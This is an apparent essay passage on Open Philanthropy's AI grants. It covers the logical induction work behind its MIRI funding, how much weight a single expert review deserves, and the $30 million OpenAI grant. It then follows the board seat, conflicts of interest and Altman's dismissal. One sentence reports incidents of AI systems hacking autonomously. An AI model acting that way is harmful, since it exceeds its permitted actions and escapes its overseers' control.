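The digits of pi show why this standard is demanding. Suppose that for one distant digit after another, the market prices "it is a 7" at 91 cents. If the digits behave like random ones, a trading program that keeps selling these shares collects 91 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 81 cents a share. The price has to move toward 10 cents to stop this. If instead the prices of all ten possible digits add up to only 80 cents, a second program can buy one share of each and make 20 cents whatever the digit is, since exactly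 one share will pay $1. Stopping the first program requires prices that follow observed frequencies, and stopping the second requires prices that are logically consistent. Each of MIRI's two earlier papers had met only one of these requirements.

The method builds such a market by including more of the possible trading programs each day. It limits how much each program can lose and combines them into one large trader that can exploit the market if any single program can. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

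This last step works even though the trader's orders depend on the prices, because the rules require orders to change continuously as prices change. Suppose the method raises the price of every share the trader would buy, up to $1, and lowers the price of every share it would sell, down to zero. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot make money. A computer can find such prices approximately, and if it makes the error small enough each day, the trader's total gains stay bounded.

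This was a clear advance on the papers Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read. But the reviewers' practical complaints still applied, because the algorithm is far too slow to use and most of its guarantees hold only in the limit.

### One enthusiastic expert

Open Philanthropy explained the increase mainly by citing a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it did not name. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding both in the field and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Dewey had lacked this kind of testimony, and staff had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research.

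Most of the advisors' opinions and arguments still left staff skeptical that the research was valuable, but staff now saw a stronger case that it had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". They also worried less about sending the wrong signal, because they had made several other grants in the area.

One favorable expert can be enough to justify a claim like this. A funder that wants a few very large successes should expect most experts to dislike many of its projects, and choosing projects by average expert opinion would rule out nearly everything unusual. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of Dewey's essay on another forum, includes a similar argument for a portfolio that includes research based on reasonable assumptions nobody else is exploring.

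How much one review should count depends heavily on how many people were asked. Suppose, for illustration, that an outstanding researcher would praise valuable work 30% of the time and worthless work 5% of the time. Praise from the only person consulted then multiplies the odds that the work is valuable by six, which would raise a 10% chance to 40%. Each unimpressed expert multiplies the odds by 70/95, or about 0.74, so if nine others had read the same work and been unimpressed, the ten opinions together would lower the chance from 10% to about 4%. Experts who share tastes or talk to one another should count for less, but their lack of enthusiasm would still lower the chance.

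Open Philanthropy did not say how many researchers had read *Logical Induction*. The earlier external reviewers had not read it, so their criticisms of other papers don't offset the new review. But staff wrote as if they had been looking for someone like this reviewer for some time, and finding one is less surprising after a long search.

Outsiders could check the paper's proofs, but they could not tell whether the reviewer had ties to MIRI, or whether the praise was for the mathematics or for its usefulness in making AI safe. That distinction matters because the technical advisors' main objection in 2016 was about usefulness. With the 2016 reviews, readers could at least see that the harshest external reviewer had misunderstood a paper's main result. An anonymized version of the new review, or even a paragraph on what the reviewer expected logical induction to be good for, would have helped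 a lot.

The timing was also awkward, because Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth reassessment for 2018 but made a three-year commitment in 2017. It had asked for a case that was easier to evaluate, yet it made the commitment because of a document that outsiders could not read. It did keep one safeguard. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant was half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to spend usefully, and it depended on other donors providing the rest.

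### More money, fewer reasons

| Year | Amount | Published reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Long assessment, with reviews of three papers |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Mainly the unpublished review |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Stipends for programmers moving into AI safety |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Pros and cons much as before |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Pros and cons much as before |

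A committee of staff and outside advisors set the last two amounts. Open Philanthropy averaged the members' votes (MIRI, 2019), which leaves readers with no single line of reasoning to examine, though it may well be a good way to choose an amount. The 2019 grant was originally $2,112,500, and Open Philanthropy added to it that November without saying why.

The 2020 grant was MIRI's largest yet. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) predicted for 2020 and 2021. That was almost nine times the yearly rate of 2016, although Open Philanthropy still said it saw the basic pros and cons similarly. If that was true, either the 2016 grant was much too small or other considerations, such as how much money was available, had become more important. The 2020 grant seems to have been Open Philanthropy's last to MIRI, and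 the reasons for stopping are not public either.

MIRI had begun keeping its work private by default for fear of speeding up AI, so it is hard to find out what the research money produced. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee said that an ambitious research project in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI covered those years, but MIRI could spend the money on anything, and the project's share of it is not public.

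According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus until about 2022. Since then it has mostly warned the public and policymakers about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy had listed public communication among its main worries in 2016. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a governance team has drafted an international agreement to halt the race to build superintelligence. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

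In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose money was also behind the early grants. This was more than any of the Open Philanthropy grants. MIRI named Moskovitz himself as the donor and did not give his reasons.

### Ten years of deep learning

The advisors' doubts about Agent Foundations were strongest for a scenario in which deep learning produced transformative AI by about 2036. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, trained first on human writing, and developers built them without any evident use of logical induction or the rest of the agenda. These systems have not yet had economic effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, but the advisors' scenario looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

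Logical induction remains a respected theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to logical uncertainty, in a discussion of how programs that can read one another's code might cooperate. But it is far from a method for making a language model safe. Even one early contributor, commenting on *What just happened?*, a 2026 history of the field by Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, called agent foundations an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems now being developed.

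In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) disagrees. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding, and hopes such understanding could help align neural networks that people built without it. He also points out that research on existing AI systems has had far more money and talent, so comparing their results is somewhat unfair.

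The advisors' forecast was also partly about their own work, which helped bring about the future they predicted. Ngo recounts in his second installment how Dario Amodei led the scaling of OpenAI's language models while Christiano worked on training them with human feedback. This doesn't make their forecast wrong, and they had better reasons for it than most people did.

Soares thought safety required a principled understanding that developers still lack, so the absence of practical uses does not refute him either. Events have gone against his hope that basic research might change which kind of AI came first.

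Dewey's bet on learning from humans was a very good prediction about methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer, became standard. In one early test that Ngo cites, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of another model more than 100 times its size. The method also helped make ChatGPT usable, which intensified the race to build more powerful AI. Dewey did not consider this side effect in his essay.

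It is still unclear whether the bet was right about safety. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that the nature of language models has removed some older worries, and offers a guess that 10% to 20% of the work of alignment is done. Ngo is less impressed, citing recent incidents in which AI systems hacked autonomously.

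Developers have also departed from the part of Dewey's proposal that was meant to provide safety, in which people would endorse the steps of a system's reasoning. Much current training instead rewards a model for reaching an answer that a computer can check, whether or not a person would approve of the reasoning.

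## Why did Open Philanthropy grant OpenAI $30 million, and what came of it?

In March 2017, between its first two grants to MIRI, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit a little over a year old. This was 60 times the first MIRI grant and more than five times what the Berkeley center had received. Although Open Philanthropy was worried about dangerous AI, it was now funding an organization that worked mostly on making AI more capable.

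### Paying for a partnership

The grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend as it wished. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its work on safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and much less from what the money paid for. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement in response.

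Open Philanthropy's staff thought their work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, a few leading labs would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Its technical advisors considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two main candidates. A funder close to such a lab could encourage safety research inside it, and the lab's standing would make safety a more respectable career elsewhere. The funder would also get to know top researchers and be better placed to react to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead.

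Staff were right about OpenAI's importance. By May 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on a lawsuit against the company. Their argument that being close to OpenAI would give them influence over it was weaker. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. But Open Philanthropy didn't discuss what he could do if the other directors disagreed with him. It also didn't discuss whether $30 million might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and wrote only that supporting OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership.

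When OpenAI launched, it emphasized distributing AI broadly as a way to reduce the risks. Open Philanthropy disagreed because it was less sure: this might be right, but so might the opposite, if institutions had to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published material closer to the second view, and Open Philanthropy's staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement. They would not be surprised by future disagreements, because the two organizations had different starting assumptions, but they thought these differences would make for productive discussion. They also counted shared values in OpenAI's favor, so they treated both agreement and disagreement as reasons to make the grant.

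Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers and wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking. It partly explained that it would pay a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. It added that OpenAI had other large funders, so the grant would not make OpenAI too dependent on Open Philanthropy. These reasons support valuing the partnership highly, but they don't explain why the grant was $30 million rather than $5 million.

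### Advisors, housemates and a fiancée

At the end of the write-up, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties affected the argument for the grant, because Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI largely on the advice of its technical advisors, two of whom worked there. It even listed "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage that would make communication easier. That was probably true, and Karnofsky must have known more about OpenAI than most funders know about a grantee, but much of what he knew would have come from friends who had chosen to work there.

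Disclosing conflicts of interest lets readers discount a judgment. Other AI researchers could judge for themselves whether OpenAI employed top talent, so that claim needed little discounting. Readers would have found it much harder to assess the claim that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned" with Open Philanthropy. Disclosure also doesn't make the decision itself less biased. To reduce bias, a funder can ask people with conflicts to step aside, or it can get a second opinion from people without them. Open Philanthropy had commissioned reviews from eight outsiders before giving MIRI $500,000. It talked with safety organizations and other AI labs before giving OpenAI $30 million, but did not publish what they thought. It also did not say whether Amodei, Christiano or Karnofsky had stepped back from any part of the decision.

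Interests can also change after a funder discloses them. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders. Daniela Amodei later worked there. Karnofsky has since disclosed that she owns equity in OpenAI and in Anthropic, a rival AI company she founded with her brother and others.

### Did OpenAI want the money or the endorsement?

OpenAI's backers had pledged about $1 billion, so some people thought that $30 million, or 3% of that, was a low price for a board seat. The blogger Ben Hoffman disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that people deciding how to help with AI safety would take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place for their money or effort. Open Philanthropy also funded other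 safety groups, including MIRI, and if those groups did not speak out about OpenAI's problems, people might assume that everyone agreed.

Commenters objected that Hoffman had assumed a social motive without evidence. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and plenty of talent, so it did not obviously need anyone's approval. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice, and that charging for the seat might have made it easier to turn away others who wanted one. Another commenter accepted most of Hoffman's analysis but thought the endorsement might be a good thing if it made AI safety look more respectable than MIRI's abrasive style had. That view fits the complaints about MIRI that Open Philanthropy had published six months earlier.

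Another reply was that donors had pledged $1 billion but OpenAI might not have received it all, so the grant might be a large share of what OpenAI could spend. Later evidence strongly supports this. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2024). If those figures include the whole grant, Open Philanthropy provided roughly a fifth of the total.

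In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wanted to expand OpenAI's computing cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, according to emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit and are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He estimated that this would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Open Philanthropy's annual payment of $10 million would have covered more than half of the total.

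This undercuts Hoffman's inference that OpenAI must have wanted something other than money. But he also wrote that if the sum was large, the grant was substantially scaling up an organization that he thought increased the risk from AI. This second objection is more serious, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### Karnofsky's years on the board

Loeber's *#13*, a history of OpenAI's board based on tax filings and archived web pages, lists Karnofsky as one of six directors at the end of 2017. Musk left in February 2018, and OpenAI (2018) named the remaining directors as Karnofsky, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman. Karnofsky was the only one of the four who had not co-founded OpenAI. The board soon grew again and had eight members by the end of 2020.

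The best public evidence that Karnofsky pushed on governance is a September 2017 email in which Shivon Zilis told Musk about a conversation with Altman. Zilis was passing messages between Musk and OpenAI's other founders, whose talks over a for-profit company had just collapsed because Brockman and Sutskever feared Musk would have too much control. According to her summary, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give substantially more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, though he had not firmly committed. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million.

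So Karnofsky may have tried to use Open Philanthropy's money to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, which is the kind of influence the grant was meant to provide. But this account is secondhand, and Altman was then trying to show Musk that a nonprofit could raise enough money. The effect also didn't last. By March 2018 Altman was working on a way for companies to invest in OpenAI for capped returns, and in 2019, with Karnofsky still on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit arm.

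Karnofsky's family ties became a much bigger problem when a group of researchers left to start Anthropic. According to *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a New York Times report quoted by Willison, a senior scientist and others asked the board to push Altman out, and left after they failed. The scientist was evidently Dario Amodei, Karnofsky's brother-in-law. If the report is right, Amodei was asking a board that included Karnofsky to remove the chief executive. Whatever Karnofsky did, people could reasonably suspect that family loyalty had influenced him, or that he had overcorrected for it.

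Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the fall of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy.

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. Staff wanted to know whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's actions or their own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how well the two sides agreed about the risks. They did not promise to publish the answers. An April 2024 copy of the write-up, from about four years after the grant's term ended, contains no review.

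Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded the grant, later answered the question about influence briefly, saying that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. Moskovitz wasn't sure what he could legally share, and added that it is hard to show what any one director has changed. These are reasonable explanations, but they leave outsiders with almost no evidence about the main benefit the grant was supposed to bring.

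### The vote to remove Altman

OpenAI announced in September 2021 that Helen Toner was joining its board (OpenAI, 2021). Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was now director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank, which Open Philanthropy had helped establish with a $55 million grant. Karnofsky had invited her to replace him, according to the encyclopedia entry *Helen Toner*. The three-year grant had ended by then, so he could probably recommend a successor but not insist on one.

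In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three directors had left earlier that year without being replaced, leaving Altman, Brockman and four others: Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. A majority of the six-member board required four votes, so a different person in Toner's seat might have saved Altman's job. The 2017 grant may therefore have contributed indirectly to this attempt to hold the head of a leading AI company to account.

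The attempt to dismiss Altman failed within days. After OpenAI's staff pushed back, he returned, and Toner and McCauley resigned. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff.

Open Philanthropy's many connections made the board look less impartial. Loeber pointed out that Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, which got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, and that Open Philanthropy also had links to Anthropic. He did not accuse anyone of acting on a conflict of interest, but he thought two of the board's six directors should not have been so closely associated.

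More evidence about the dismissal emerged in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to directors not being informed, the Daily Journal reported. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She did not believe him, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

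The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about his donations and OpenAI's structure, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman. But Toner's testimony weakens the original case for the grant. Open Philanthropy had expected closeness to a leading lab to bring knowledge as well as influence. Karnofsky may well have gained that knowledge from his weekly visits in the early years, but by late 2022 even a director could be unaware of the launch of OpenAI's most important product.

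Christiano, who was named in the 2017 disclosure, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. The foundation is the nonprofit that remains nominally in charge of the company. He also joined the committee that oversees the company's safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation says he will be a nonvoting observer on the company's own board.

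### Would OpenAI have managed without the grant?

Karnofsky defended the grant in January 2023, ten months before the vote on Altman, in the podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him about giving that might do harm. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said the grant was a separate matter, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The published transcript is garbled where he gives his overall verdict, but he seems to have counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

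Moskovitz looked more closely at what would have happened without the grant, rereading messages from 2016 and talking with Karnofsky. He concluded it was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started anyway. This is hard to dispute, since OpenAI was already running when it received the money. He thought the most likely difference was that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019. On this view, the grant might even have slowed AI progress a little by delaying investment.

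The lawsuit emails support part of Moskovitz's account. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it. But Moskovitz's suggestion that OpenAI could have drawn on up to $1 billion from its original funders looks wrong. In September 2017 Musk had threatened to stop paying until the other founders committed to staying, and Altman was then confident of raising only tens of millions in donations.

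Critics also argued that more money gives a lab more chances at a breakthrough, which makes it much easier to attract investors. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, $30 million pays for thirty experiments, with a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). Moskovitz rejected this argument because he had been on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, where an exciting story and smaller milestones had been enough to attract investors.

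The grant may have both paid for some research that would otherwise have happened later and postponed the much larger sums that came from investors. Nobody has published an estimate of which effect was bigger. Moskovitz's guess that the grant didn't speed things up is plausible, but he is judging his own donation.

### Was it a foreseeable mistake?

In 2024, after OpenAI's board had failed to remove Altman, some critics argued that the grant had been an obvious mistake from the start. In their view, private companies rarely turn down huge profits and power, so OpenAI was always likely to put progress ahead of safety. They thought the board seat had achieved little and that the grant had encouraged people to work at OpenAI. They wanted outsiders to reexamine other major decisions by those involved, including Karnofsky and Christiano.

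Defenders answered that a bad outcome doesn't prove the decision was bad. When the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave him a real chance of staying out. If he had, the critics would probably have thought much better of the board seat. It is also unclear how else Open Philanthropy should have spent the money. It could have funded MIRI at its 2016 budget for about 15 years, but it had good reasons to doubt that this would have helped more.

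The defenders are right that Altman's return is weak evidence about the choice made in 2017, but at least one problem was visible then. Open Philanthropy had named DeepMind as the other leading lab, and DeepMind spent around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, according to an email from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy included in the lawsuit. To compete, OpenAI would need far more than Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year, and whoever provided the rest would have more influence. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer said Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, which is more than 400 times the grant.

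Open Philanthropy could have asked for terms that would protect its influence once bigger funders arrived, such as a right to choose Karnofsky's successor or a say in any change to OpenAI's nonprofit structure. OpenAI might have refused. The agreement may have included some protection of this kind, but the write-up doesn't mention any.
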